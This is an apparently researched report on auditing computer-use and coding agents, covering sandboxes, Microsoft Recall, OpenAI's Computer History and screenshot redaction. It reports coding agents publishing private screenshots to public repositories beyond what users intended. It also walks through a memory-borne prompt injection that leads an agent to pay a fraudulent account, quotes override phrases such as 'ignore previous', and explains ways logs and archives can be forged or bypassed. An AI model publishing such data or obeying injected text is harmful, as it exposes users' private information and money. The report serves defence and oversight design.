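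A tag of this kind probably works better for coding agents than for computer-use agents. When a coding agent starts a program to delete a file, the tag can carry over to that program. But if a computer-use agent clicks Delete in a File Explorer window that the son had already opened, File Explorer deletes the file, and it has no tag because the son started it. To attribute that click to the agent, Windows would have to mark the mouse input itself as coming from the agent, or the agent's application would have to log the time of each click so that someone could match it to the deletion.

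Connectors packaged as MCP bundles, a common format, cannot run in the contained session. Microsoft offers a setting, intended for testing, that lets them run with fewer protections. An owner who turns it on to get a connector working may give up the separate identity without noticing.

macOS has a sandbox too, called Seatbelt, but it addresses a different problem. Holmwood reports that OpenAI's Codex uses it to limit what code can do on a Mac, and that MXC has an experimental macOS version built on it. The developer supplies a profile that forbids everything except what it lists, such as reading one folder and writing to another. It can also block access to the clipboard and the screen. The program still runs under the Mac user's account, as with process isolation on Windows, so a log organised by account would name the user. Seatbelt also cannot filter network traffic by website name. In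 MXC's version, a list of permitted sites ends up allowing all of them.

MXC's session isolation relies on a Windows component, and MXC offers no macOS equivalent. A Mac owner can get part of the same effect by manually creating a second user account and running the agent in it. This would separate the agent's files and desktop from the owner's, but the owner would have to set up shared folders and remember to switch accounts, which few people are likely to do for a small task like handling an electricity bill.

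### Shared files and administrators

Even a perfectly isolated agent has to hand over its work, usually through a shared folder. Suppose the agent is asked to free up disk space and saves a short script in Documents. The son double-clicks it the next day, and it deletes the family's photographs. The event log correctly records that the son's account deleted them. To trace the loss to the agent, an investigator also has to know that the agent's account created the script. The log must therefore cover file creation as well as deletion, and be kept long enough to include both events.

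The reverse can happen too. The son could put a document in the shared folder with instructions to delete the insurance policy, and the agent might obey. The log would then name the agent, and only the document's content would point to the son. Both entries are accurate, but the account named in each only identifies who carried out the action, and someone else may have caused it.

Administrators pose a harder problem because the log entries may be false. Under Microsoft's principles, only the person an agent acts for should have special access to it, not administrators or system programs. If Windows fully enforced this, the mother could administer the laptop without being able to interfere with her son's agent. But a Windows administrator can normally clear the event log and change what it records, and can usually find a way to run a program under another account. The mother could delete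 a file using the agent's account, so that the deletion is logged under the agent's name, and then blame the developer.

An outside witness would not help, because the entry was misleading from the start. The bank or the developer would need a second record that she doesn't control to expose it. The developer's transcript might be enough, since it would show whether the model ever issued the deletion command.

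On a work computer, the employer has the administrator's power. An employee who says that the agent deleted a file depends on a record that the employer configured, collected and can search. Even if Windows attributed the deletion correctly, the employee would have no way to check it. The company could prevent the people who manage its laptops from altering the stored record, and let the employee see the entries relevant to the dispute. If a cryptographic fingerprint of the record were held outside the company, the employee could also verify that nobody had edited those entries after the dispute began.

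## Microsoft Recall's encrypted archive of screenshots

Microsoft Recall saves pictures of the screen every few seconds so that people can later find something they saw by describing it. Microsoft designed the archive to keep out even administrators, who can clear the ordinary Windows event log. An agent's log on a shared laptop lacks this protection.

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models locally. The first version did not encrypt its database. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool, TotalRecall, to demonstrate the weakness, and Microsoft put the feature on hold in June. Microsoft gave testers a redesigned version later that year and released it widely in April 2025.

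### From the screen to the archive

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes Recall's new design. Suppose the mother turns on Recall in her Windows account, and her son uses that account to ask the agent to pay the electricity bill.

Recall saves no screenshots until the user opts in, and each person with an account on the computer decides separately. The user must also register a face or fingerprint with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system. Recall does not ask for consent from other people whose emails appear in the screenshots.

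Windows then takes a snapshot whenever the screen differs from the previous snapshot. With each one, it stores the time, the window's title and how long the user spent in the app. It does not record sound or continuous video.

Software on the laptop extracts the text from each snapshot and converts text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A search for "medical test" could find the aunt's email even if she wrote only "biopsy". The vectors can also reveal private content, so Recall encrypts them along with the snapshots.

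By default, Recall does not save a snapshot when its filter detects a password, national ID number or card number. Recall also leaves out private browsing in supported browsers, and the user can list other apps and websites to exclude. Microsoft warns that parts of an excluded site can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history or in a tab that is open in the background. If the mother excluded her webmail, a tab titled "biopsy result" could still end up in the archive.

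Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the computer, protects the keys and ties them to the user's Windows Hello identity. A thief who removed the drive would find the snapshots encrypted, and the son could not open his mother's from his own account.

Recall decrypts and searches the snapshots in an enclave, an area of memory that neither an administrator nor Windows itself can read. When the mother signs in with Windows Hello, the enclave decrypts the snapshots she asks for and passes them to the program that displays her timeline. Her permission expires after a time, and Recall limits how quickly anyone can make requests. The timeline program runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft classes it as "untrusted".

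### Retention and the employer's powers

Users can keep snapshots for 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or without a time limit. Microsoft's documents give different defaults. *Set maximum duration for storing snapshots used by Recall*, a copy of a Windows policy description, gives 90 days, whereas Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* states that snapshots remain until they fill the space set aside for them. The difference probably arose when test versions of Windows began setting new PCs to 90 days.

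Recall's default storage limit for snapshots is 25 GB on a computer with 256 GB of storage, 75 GB on one with 512 GB, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. When the space is full, Recall deletes the oldest snapshots first. Users can also delete a single snapshot, all snapshots from a period of time, everything from one app or website, or the whole archive.

On computers that an organisation manages, Windows removes Recall by default. Administrators can make it available, but they cannot start saving snapshots for an employee or view the snapshots, so an employer cannot use Recall to watch its staff. On the Enterprise and Education editions of Windows, they can cap the storage space and retention period and exclude apps and websites. They can also withdraw permission for Recall, which deletes every snapshot already on the machine, including any that the employee might have wanted to keep.

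### Tests of the filter

The journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter twice with real and invented data. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* reports the first tests, from December 2024. Piltch repeated and extended them for The Register in August 2025, and TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?* summarises the results.

| On the screen | December 2024 | August 2025 |
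|---|---|---|
| Card details on a web form Piltch had made | Saved, although the form asked for a "credit card number" | Not saved if the page had labels such as "enter payment info"; saved without them |
| Usernames and passwords in a text file | Saved | Not saved if the file contained the word "password"; saved otherwise |
| Card details at two online shops | Not saved | Not reported |
| Loan application with a Social Security number | Saved | Not reported |
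| Online bank account | Not reported | Balance and deposits saved, account number not saved |
| Photo of a passport | Not reported | Not saved; saved when another window covered part of it |

The filter had improved, but it still seemed to rely on labels near the sensitive details. Piltch's tests show that it can miss a card number in plain view, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use, because Piltch chose cases that were likely to cause trouble.

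This filter would probably miss the aunt's diagnosis even if it worked perfectly, because a sentence about a tumour, unlike a card number, has no fixed format. Researchers are trying to redact a wider range of private content from screenshots before they are stored.

The filter can also be a problem for an investigator when it works. At the two online shops, Recall saved either the screens before and after the card form or a blank form. If the agent paid the electricity bill by card, the archive could lack the screenshot showing the amount it entered. Microsoft offers organisations a more precise method. Data-loss-prevention software, which enforces a company's rules on confidential data, can identify a window with protected content, and Recall then removes only that window from the snapshot.

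### Applications that block capture

The developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, did not want to depend on Microsoft's filter. Windows lets an application exclude its own window from screenshots, a feature that video services use to prevent copying. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal began using this feature by default on Windows 11 in May 2025. A screenshot of the desktop now shows a blank area where the conversation would be.

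The mark blocks every screenshot, even those the user wants, and it can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision. Users can turn it off after confirming a warning. It also protects messages only on the computer where it is turned on. Even if the aunt sent her news through Signal and blocked capture on her own computer, the mother's laptop could save the message if the mother had turned the protection off.

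jlund complains that Microsoft gave developers no setting that would exclude an app from Recall alone, although Recall leaves out private browsing by default. The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have also added features that block Recall, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*.

The mark also hides Signal's window from a computer-use agent that works from ordinary screenshots, so the agent can't leak conversations shown there. But if the agent can still reach the app, for example through the keyboard or the accessibility tree, it could send a message that no screenshot shows. A log would then need an event record of the typed text. jlund expects agents to be a greater threat than Recall, and wants operating systems to let apps deny agents access to sensitive content.

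### TotalRecall Reloaded

Someone who knows the user's PIN can open Recall without any special software. Microsoft describes the PIN as a fallback in case the face or fingerprint sensor breaks. In the 2024 tests, Tom's Hardware signed in with a four-digit PIN and viewed the timeline from another computer through a remote-access program. A son who knew his mother's PIN could read her archive.

In 2026 Hagenah found a way into the archive that did not require the PIN. A new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, targets the timeline program, which receives snapshots after the enclave has decrypted them. Windows does not stop other software running under the same account from interfering with that program. The tool waits until the user opens Recall and signs in, then requests the archive's contents through the same channels as the timeline. It needs no administrator rights. It does not attack the encryption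 or the enclave, and Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid."

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March. The company closed the case on 3 April, concluding that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". David Weston, a Microsoft vice president responsible for security, said in a statement reprinted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* that the tool does not cross a security boundary or gain unauthorised access. He added that the time limit on each sign-in and the restrictions on rapid requests limit the damage.

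This is because Windows generally gives software the permissions of the person who runs it, so it makes little distinction between the mother's timeline and a malicious program she has started by accident. PC Gamer suggests that a complete fix would probably require changing the foundations of the operating system.

Microsoft's description of the design supports both sides. Microsoft warned in 2024 that the timeline program was untrusted. But it also wrote that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, which is what Hagenah's tool does. According to TechSpot, Hagenah also says the tool can get around the time limit by querying the database repeatedly.

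Even without a sign-in, Hagenah's tool could retrieve the most recent snapshots and some information about the archive, and it could delete the entire archive. Microsoft's defence is weaker here, because the company had stated that snapshots become available only after the user signs in.

A computer-use agent working in the mother's account has her permissions. If hidden instructions in an email caused the agent to install a malicious program, that program could wait for her to open Recall and then copy months of her snapshots. The program could also delete the archive, including any snapshots of the agent's mistake. Running the agent under a separate Windows account would protect her snapshots, since Recall does not share them between accounts.

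### Could Recall serve as an agent's log?

Recall may be the only visual record a household has of an agent's actions, although Microsoft did not design it as an audit log. If the electricity company received €840 instead of €84, the mother could search her snapshots for the payment page and might find one showing the wrong amount.

The picture would not show who typed it. Microsoft's description of the stored details includes no clicks or keystrokes, and nothing that would distinguish the agent from the son. Recall can also miss actions between two snapshots, and a command that deletes a file in the background may not change the screen. If the agent ran on another computer, Recall might record nothing, since by default it leaves out sessions in several remote-desktop programs.

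Recall would collect far more about the family than about the agent. If the mother's account is in use for four hours a day and the agent works for ten minutes of that, the agent accounts for about 4% of the recorded time. The rest is the family's own browsing, which also fills the storage space and can cause Recall to delete the screenshots of the payment. Even the 90-day limit leaves little margin. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach after 83 days, when screenshots of it would have been a week from deletion under that limit.

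Recall could not simply record the agent's separate desktop instead. It requires a face or fingerprint for each account, and an agent has neither.

Sharing the evidence would be awkward too. The household pays its bills in euros, so it probably lives in the European Economic Area, where users can export their Recall snapshots. They can export the last seven days, the last 30 days, or everything, or export new snapshots continuously. To export one picture of the payment page for the bank, the mother would have to include at least a week of snapshots. She could copy the picture out of Recall instead, but the bank could not tell whether she had edited it.

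### Secrecy and integrity

Recall's most serious weakness as an audit log is that the person under investigation may be able to delete the evidence. Easy deletion is useful in a personal memory aid, but here it would let the son delete the screenshots from the ten minutes around the payment.

Encryption would not reveal a deletion. It keeps the content secret, but an audit log also needs integrity, so that a missing entry leaves a trace. If the archive holds 100 snapshots and the son deletes number 57, the other 99 still open because each has its own key. Microsoft's published design describes no way for an investigator to tell that there were once 100.

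According to iTnews, Recall encrypts snapshots with AES-256-GCM, which adds a check value to each encrypted item. If someone without the key alters a snapshot, the check fails when Recall tries to open it. But each check covers only one item, so it cannot show that a whole item is missing.

| Event | Encrypted archive like Recall's | Unencrypted hash chain with an outside witness |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the files | The thief cannot read them | The thief can read everything |
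| Someone without the key alters an entry | The entry fails its check | The chain no longer matches the witness's copy |
| Someone deletes an entry | The remaining entries open normally | The chain no longer matches the witness's copy |

The last column applies to entries made before the most recent anchor. A log of an agent's work needs both kinds of protection, because it contains private material and someone may have a reason to remove part of it.

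### Parts worth reusing in an agent's log

A narrower log would benefit most from the enclave in Recall's design. The enclave could keep the log's latest fingerprint and signing key out of the administrator's reach, as in CUSTOS, and Microsoft has already put working enclaves into laptops on the market.

Recall's enclave also uses counters that can only go up. Microsoft uses them to keep malicious users from flooding the system with requests, but the same kind of counter could reveal that someone had replaced an audit log with an older copy.

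Recall's separate keys already suit the household's private log, in which destroying a key deletes one entry. The enclave could destroy a key only after recording the deletion.

Recall protects its settings inside the enclave and restores secure defaults if it detects tampering. An audit log would need different defaults. A screenshot archive is safest when it is off, but if damaging the settings of an agent's log turned the log off, an intruder could easily avoid leaving evidence. It would be safer to stop the agent until the user restores the log.

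Hagenah's finding matters most when someone opens the log. Recall is a search tool, so users are expected to open it often, and each sign-in gives malicious software another chance to read the archive. A household might consult an agent's log only once or twice a year. The enclave could release only the entries an investigator requested, such as the 12 the bank wanted, and withhold the rest until the owner signed in again. Malicious software could still copy those 12 entries, but it couldn't copy the whole history.

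None of this would guarantee that the pictures were genuine. Recall uses Windows' general screenshot functions, so software that had taken control of Windows could supply a false image before the enclave encrypted it.

Microsoft may not develop Recall much further in its present form. Windows Central reports that the company put the feature under review in 2026 after complaints from users. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reports that in October Microsoft was testing Context Vault, an app that takes no regular screenshots and has people add material by hand. Context Vault would not capture the aunt's email unless somebody chose to save it, but it would be useless as a log because people would not know to save evidence of mistakes they had not noticed. Meanwhile, OpenAI has brought a feature much like Recall to the Mac, according to Windows Central's *Mac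 users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*.

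## OpenAI's Chronicle and Computer History

OpenAI has made two features for the Mac that, like Recall, keep a history of what a person does on the computer. Chronicle, released in April 2026, took screenshots. Computer History replaced it in August and records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. Both turn this activity into written notes, called memories, which ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read in later conversations.

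### Why people turn them on

An assistant usually starts a conversation without information about what the user has been doing in other programs. OpenAI's documentation page *Chronicle* presents the feature as a way for users to avoid explaining this every time. If a memory mentions a file or a Slack discussion, Codex can use the memory to find the original and read that instead. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives a similar example for Computer History, with a user asking for "the planning document I was working on yesterday". Computer History can also detect a repeated series of steps and offer to turn it into a skill that the agent can carry out.

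In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the reviewer, who works in many apps, was tired of explaining the same background to Codex in every thread. After a few hours with the feature on, ChatGPT correctly answered questions about the day's work. When asked to send a draft to a colleague, Codex found the file and put it in the right Messages conversation. The reviewer was enthusiastic but thought a few contrived examples could not show how useful the feature would be.

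### Chronicle's screenshots

Chronicle was a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. It saved screenshots in a temporary folder on the Mac and periodically started a short Codex session to summarise them. That session could send OpenAI's servers selected screenshots, text extracted from them, timing information and local file paths. OpenAI says it did not store the screenshots after processing unless the law required it, and did not train models on them.

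According to the documentation, captures more than six hours old are deleted "while Chronicle is running". It is unclear from this what happens to the last few hours of screenshots when someone turns Chronicle off.

The summaries came back to the Mac as unencrypted Markdown files, which any text editor can open. When Codex later used a memory, its content went to OpenAI again as part of the new conversation, and OpenAI could train on it if the user's settings allowed.

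### Computer History's events

macOS has accessibility functions that let screen readers find out what is on the screen and which control a person is using. Computer History reads the same information. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it takes no screenshots or screen recordings and does not record sound.

Kaspersky's *Dear diary* reports that these functions expose window titles, blocks of text, image captions, the names of buttons a person clicks, and text as the person types it. They do not expose the content of photos and videos, or passwords hidden by dots. Kaspersky cites forensic researchers who counted about 3,500 events in two hours of normal use, or about 29 a minute.

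The events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, according to *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's servers process them in a temporary Codex session and, as with Chronicle, keep nothing afterwards unless the law requires it. The resulting memory files stay on the Mac until the user deletes them. In the MacStories test, the feature wrote a new file every ten minutes, and the one the reviewer examined was almost 700 words long. At that rate and length, an eight-hour day would produce 48 files totaling more than 33,000 words.

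macOS keeps the raw events in a storage area reserved for ChatGPT, but any program running under the same user account may be able to open the readable summaries. FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, would protect the summaries from a thief who took the Mac while it was switched off, but not from a malicious program or a relative using the unlocked computer. Kaspersky, which sells security software, expects criminals to adapt their data-stealing programs to collect these files.

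A chat that draws on a memory creates another copy of it. According to Kaspersky, OpenAI stores that copy under the same rules as the rest of the chat, so deleting the file on the Mac would presumably not delete the copy. Tarre adds that a chat may also include interaction events, so part of the raw record could last well beyond 48 hours.

### Controls and consent

Computer History is off by default and works only if the user has also turned on ChatGPT's Memories setting. Users can pause it from the menu bar and choose which apps and websites to include. They can delete single entries, everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the whole history. Computer History never includes private browsing. Chronicle's documentation describes a pause button and files that users can delete, but no way to exclude a particular app.

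OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes state that in a company workspace, an administrator must enable the feature before any member can choose to turn it on. On Enterprise plans, the administrator can limit the feature to certain roles, and enabling it does not start recording for anyone. But an employer that manages the Mac could probably read the memory files directly, because they are plain text. Recall, by contrast, does not give administrators access to its snapshots.

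OpenAI did not offer Chronicle in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. Computer History was also unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland when it launched on 13 August, but OpenAI opened it to Pro and Business users there a week later. Launch-week articles that describe Europe as excluded, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, are therefore out of date on that point. OpenAI gives no reason for the regional limits in the Chronicle documentation or the release notes.

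The people who write to the user can't use any of these controls. OpenAI advises users to turn Computer History off when communicating with others, unless those people have given express consent beforehand. The MacStories reviewer doubted that many users would do this, even though it takes one click. Kaspersky points out that a correspondent who sets messages to disappear may not know that a summary of them remains on someone else's Mac.

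If the mother in the household example had a Mac, following this advice would mean asking her sister's permission or excluding her own webmail. Excluding webmail is more reliable because she only has to set it once, but she could then no longer ask ChatGPT whom she had emailed about something, which is one of the feature's attractions.

### A minute spent writing an email

Suppose the mother has not excluded her webmail. She opens her sister's email about the biopsy, which includes a photo of the scan. She clicks Reply and types "Is it the kind that runs in families?" She then deletes the question, types "Thinking of you, I'll ring tonight" and clicks Send. Her bank balance is visible in another window.

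OpenAI does not state how often Chronicle took screenshots. For the table, we assume two screenshots, one ten seconds into the minute and one just before she clicks Send.

| Content | Two screenshots | Input events and accessibility text |
|---|---|---|
| The aunt's email | Visible | Probably included as a block of text |
| Photo of the scan | Visible | Missing, though a caption or file name may appear |
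| The deleted question | Missing | Probably included, since she typed it |
| The reply she sent | Visible | Probably included |
| The click on Send | Missing | Included, with the name of the button |

The screenshots also show her bank balance, which is unrelated to the email. With events, she could exclude the bank's website without excluding the rest of the browser. Computer History therefore removes some private material, especially pictures and anything in the background.

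It can also add something that no screenshot caught, such as the question she deleted. That question may be the most private sentence from that minute, because it is about her own health and she decided not to send it.

Accounts differ on how much typing the feature keeps. Daniel Vaughan's *Computer History* (2026), an article on a developer's blog, says the feature summarises typing rather than recording it word for word. But his earlier article on the same blog, *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline* (2026), warns that the events can include passwords and access keys typed in a monitored app. Kaspersky also describes the feature as reading text while the user types. Most likely, the temporary events contain the typed words, while the lasting memory contains a summary.

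Even a summary would probably reveal the diagnosis. A model could write, from either the screenshots or the events, that the user replied to her sister about a biopsy. That summary would be smaller than a screenshot and quicker to search, so leaving out the screenshots does not by itself make the record less sensitive.

The events show the order of her actions, including the click on Send, which is an advantage for an investigator. But they might not show the cause of an agent's mistake. For example, an agent that works from screenshots could follow instructions written inside a picture, and the accessibility text might not include them.

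### Why neither feature is an audit log

Both features record the person's work so that an assistant can help with it. Daniel Vaughan distinguishes Computer History from Codex's ordinary memory, which holds what the agent itself did in earlier sessions. The memory file that MacStories quotes attributes every action to "the user". If an agent were clicking through apps on the same Mac, its actions might appear in such a file as the owner's.

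The file also mixes observations with guesses. It records, in careful wording, that the reviewer had queued an image for upload but that "no completed upload" was observed. It also records a visit to the ChatGPT settings as "likely related" to the article the reviewer was writing. Such guesses help an assistant decide what the user may want, but in a dispute somebody would need to check them against the record of events, which is gone after 48 hours.

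Suppose the mother's bank statement arrives three weeks after the agent paid €840 instead of €84. The memory for that morning might record that the user paid an electricity bill in Safari, but not the amount or who typed it. The Mac would no longer have the events, and OpenAI would not have kept them unless the law required it.

Anyone with access to the account can also rewrite the summary. OpenAI's Chronicle documentation says users can edit the files to make Codex forget something, though it advises against adding information by hand. People should be able to correct an assistant's notes about them, but the son could also use a text editor to change "paid the electricity bill" to "read the news", and the documentation describes no hash chain or other way to detect the change. An outside witness could expose a later edit, but not a mistake in the model's original summary.

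The memories could still help an investigator know where to look. An entry that places a payment between 10:10 and 10:20 would narrow the search of the bank's records and the browser's history. A missing entry would be weak evidence that no payment was made, because the user may have paused collection or excluded the site.

### Hostile text in the memories

OpenAI warns that both features increase the risk of prompt injection. An ordinary agent usually encounters hidden instructions only on pages that are part of its current task. A recorder also captures pages the person only glanced at, and a memory can carry text from those pages into a later task.

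The model that summarises the activity reads the hostile text first and might follow it. If it instead copies the text into a memory, another session may read it days later, after the person has closed the page. By then the text is part of the assistant's notes, and Daniel Vaughan warns that Codex may treat it as authoritative.

In the household, the mother might skim a fake page comparing electricity prices. The page states that customers of her electricity company must now pay into a new account, and gives the account number. The summary keeps the number as useful context. Three weeks later, her son asks the agent to pay the bill, and the agent finds the fraudulent number in its memory.

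Daniel Vaughan notes that the memories do not expire automatically. The command-line version of Codex reads them too, without asking for separate permission. As a partial defence, the later article offers a short program that blocks any tool call containing phrases such as "ignore previous" or "new instructions", and describes this method as coarse. The program would not stop the fake payment notice, which contains no such phrase and looks like an ordinary statement of fact.

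OpenAI also recommends pausing collection when working with untrusted content, according to Daniel Vaughan. Pausing helps when the user already suspects a website, but the mother had no reason to suspect a price comparison. Limiting collection to a few chosen apps and sites would protect her better, because it would keep out an unfamiliar page without her having to judge it. A malicious program on the Mac could still write the false account number directly into a memory file.

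An investigator who found the wrong number in the memory would want to know whether it came from a web page, a malicious program or the son. The event that could identify the page would be gone after 48 hours. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the inputs to each of an agent's memories for as long as that memory lasts, which would preserve the evidence. But for a feature that records the person all day, this would also keep much of what she had read and typed, including the question she deleted.

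## Screenshots published by coding agents, and redaction before storage

A screenshot can leave a computer without an intruder if an agent publishes it. In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. Anyone could download them. According to Glow's *PixelLeak*, each case the company investigated began when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked, and the images served as evidence for a reviewer.

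### How the agents came to publish the images

When a coding agent fixes the layout of a page, the developer's colleague may need to see screenshots from before and after the change. A person can add these to the proposed change on GitHub using a web browser. Coding agents type commands instead, and GitHub's command-line tool had no way to attach an image, so agents put the screenshots in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open.

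Glow reproduced the behaviour with a private Minesweeper project. It asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change the colour of the header and show the result. The agent created a public repository for its two screenshots, writing in its reasoning that reviewers would not be able to see images stored in the private repository. In the passage Glow quotes, the agent did not mention who else could see them. This one demonstration shows that an ordinary request can lead an agent to publish screenshots, but not how often that happens.

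Some of the images contained sensitive business information. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent posted a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, the images showed a screen for withdrawing dollars on behalf of a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week and used it on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

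In about a third of the affected organisations, developers used an open-source program called gitshot, which puts review images online. At several of the larger ones, an agent found the program and used it because GitHub's own tool could not attach pictures. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the exact number of organisations.

### Why company checks missed them

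Many companies scan their code for passwords and access keys. Glow warns that these scanners "read text, not pixels", so they miss a key that appears only in a picture. Adding text recognition would help them catch keys but probably not a customer's bill, which contains nothing that looks like a password.

In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that searched only its own GitHub account would miss them. Glow advises companies to start with the accounts of people who contribute to their private projects, including those who have left. It also warns that images attached to a release (a packaged version of a project) don't appear in the ordinary list of files.

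A log of the agent's commands would have been easier to check than the pictures, because a simple rule could flag or block the command that creates a public repository. The log could also show whether the employee or the agent had created the repository, which the GitHub username does not.

Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub's command-line tool can now attach images, but that agents' previously saved skills still contain the old method. It also notes that all the figures come from one vendor.

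Private individuals face the same risk. *feat(red-team): screenshot PII upload eval for coding agents* (christso, 2026) describes a user who gave an agent a screenshot of their financial dashboard and asked it to file a bug report. The agent uploaded the unaltered screenshot to a public image host and linked to it from GitHub, exposing the user's income, expenses and account history. The upload would have done much less harm if software had already removed those details.

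### How redaction works

Recall's filter skips a whole snapshot when it detects a card number, whereas redaction keeps the picture and removes only the sensitive parts. For a screenshot of the electricity company's payment page beside the mother's webmail, software on the laptop would take four steps:

1. It finds the words and their positions, along with any buttons, icons and photos.
2. It decides which of these are sensitive.
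3. It covers the sensitive ones or replaces them with labels.
4. It stores the altered picture and deletes the original.

Errors in the first step affect the later steps. If an address runs over two lines, the software may treat the lines as separate items and mask only one. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) describes a system that joins such fragments before classifying them. On screenshots from an outside test set, the system completely covered 86.0% of private items, compared with 72.2% without the joining step. About 7% of the private content was still visible. On a phone from 2022, the system took 1.4 seconds per screenshot, most of it for text recognition.

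Classification is difficult because the same detail can be harmless in one place and private in another. The mother's address belongs on the payment form but not in a screenshot for a public bug report. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a program that uses the task, the recipient and the user's rules to choose whether to release the screenshot, mask it or ask the user. On 832 constructed cases, the program's accuracy was 53.3% without stored rules and 71.7% with them. Masking was the right answer in 438 of the cases, so a program that always masked would have scored 52.6%, almost as high as MaskClaw without the rules.

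### How much the filters find

Computer screens seem to be much harder to redact than phone screens. For *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people marked the private items in 4,080 screenshots from real agent sessions. On average, eight general-purpose AI models located 52.9% of these items on Android phones but only 13.5% on PCs, where screens are denser and contain more text. The models were better at judging whether a screenshot contained anything private, averaging 89.0% on phones and 63.3% on PCs.

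*ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) tested redaction on 190 artificial desktop screenshots. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully redacted only 4.2% of them. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data in text, fully redacted 0.5%. The models could often read the private details but did not mark their positions accurately enough to redact them.

A small detector trained for this task fully redacted 95.3% of the same screenshots. However, the same program generated both the training and test images, and Beaumont expects worse results on real screens. Beaumont is also connected with the screen-recording tool screenpipe, a possible conflict of interest.

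In *WebPII*, Zhao (2026) also got better results from a specialised detector, using 44,865 artificial images of shopping pages. The images include half-completed forms, which an agent's screenshots often capture, and order numbers and dates, which can identify a person indirectly. Zhao cites research in which the shop and date of four card purchases were enough to identify 90% of 1.1 million people.

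Zhao's detector scored 0.753 out of 1 on pages from a shop that was not in the training data, while text recognition combined with Presidio scored 0.183. The detector took 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. But it puts personal details and product descriptions in the same category, so the score does not show that it can tell private text from harmless text.

### Effects on the agent's work

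Most of this research is about masking a screenshot before it goes to the agent's model on a remote server. Masking keeps private details from the developer, but it can also hide something the agent needs.

| Test | Agent's model | Success without masking | Success with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 phone tasks (Yuan and Li) | Gemini 3 Flash | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| The same 138 tasks (Yuan and Li) | GPT-4o | 45.7% | 42.0% |
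| 116 phone tasks (Shen and colleagues) | GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 55.2% |
| Clicking the right spot in 970 phone screenshots (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.5% | 70.6% |

The improvement for Gemini amounts to three tasks and is probably due to chance. Yuan and Li limit the damage by replacing each private value with a label. If the agent has to enter a phone number, it returns the label, and software on the device fills in the real number. In 30 test runs that required such a value, agents succeeded 17 times with one model and 20 times with another.

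Masking more information can also make agents fail more often. In a trial on live phone tasks, Wang and colleagues found that success fell moderately when they masked only high-risk details and greatly when they also masked less sensitive material. Shen and colleagues tested a version of their filter that ignored what the task required. It cut their leakage score to 0.028, but the agent fully completed only 9 of 28 tasks. More than half of the other runs ended before the agent reached the private screens.

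The software can avoid this drawback by giving the agent the original screenshot and masking only the stored copy, though the developer then receives the original. Little is known about how well either approach would work on a laptop, since all the success rates in the table come from phones. None of these experiments tested whether an investigator could still find the cause of a mistake from the masked screenshots.

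### Four misses in 200 items

Even a very good filter will miss something in a long session. Suppose the agent takes forty screenshots while paying the electricity bill, and each contains five private items, for a total of 200. If the filter catches each item with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the average number it misses is

200 × 0.02 = 4.

The probability that it catches all of them is

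0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

so fewer than 2% of sessions would be free of leaks. For an even chance of a clean session, the filter would have to catch about 99.65% of items. At the 86% that Yuan and Li measured, it would miss an average of 28.

In practice the filter's errors are not independent, because the same item can appear in many screenshots. If the aunt's email is visible in all forty and the filter has a separate 2% chance of missing it each time, the chance of at least one readable copy is about 55%. If the filter always treats the email the same way, the chance is 2%, but a failure leaves all forty copies readable.

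One remedy is to store each private detail the filter finds and search every other screenshot for it. Yuan and Li's system can keep a local list of the user's known private details for this purpose. The list needs protection too, because it puts those details in one place.

### When masking removes the evidence

If the agent pays €840 instead of €84, a filter that covers amounts and account numbers hides what the bank needs to see. Shen and colleagues' approach, which keeps whatever the task requires, would leave the amount visible but cover the aunt's email, because the task doesn't require it. The screenshots would then show a mistyped amount, but not instructions hidden in the email.

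Masking a screenshot before the model receives it is better for both privacy and investigation, as long as the log shows which areas were covered. The stored picture then shows exactly what the model saw, and text under the mask cannot have influenced the agent through that picture. If the software masks only the stored copy, the agent may have followed instructions that are missing from the log. However, early masking can cause mistakes. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the mask hid the thumbnails that the agent needed to find a receipt.

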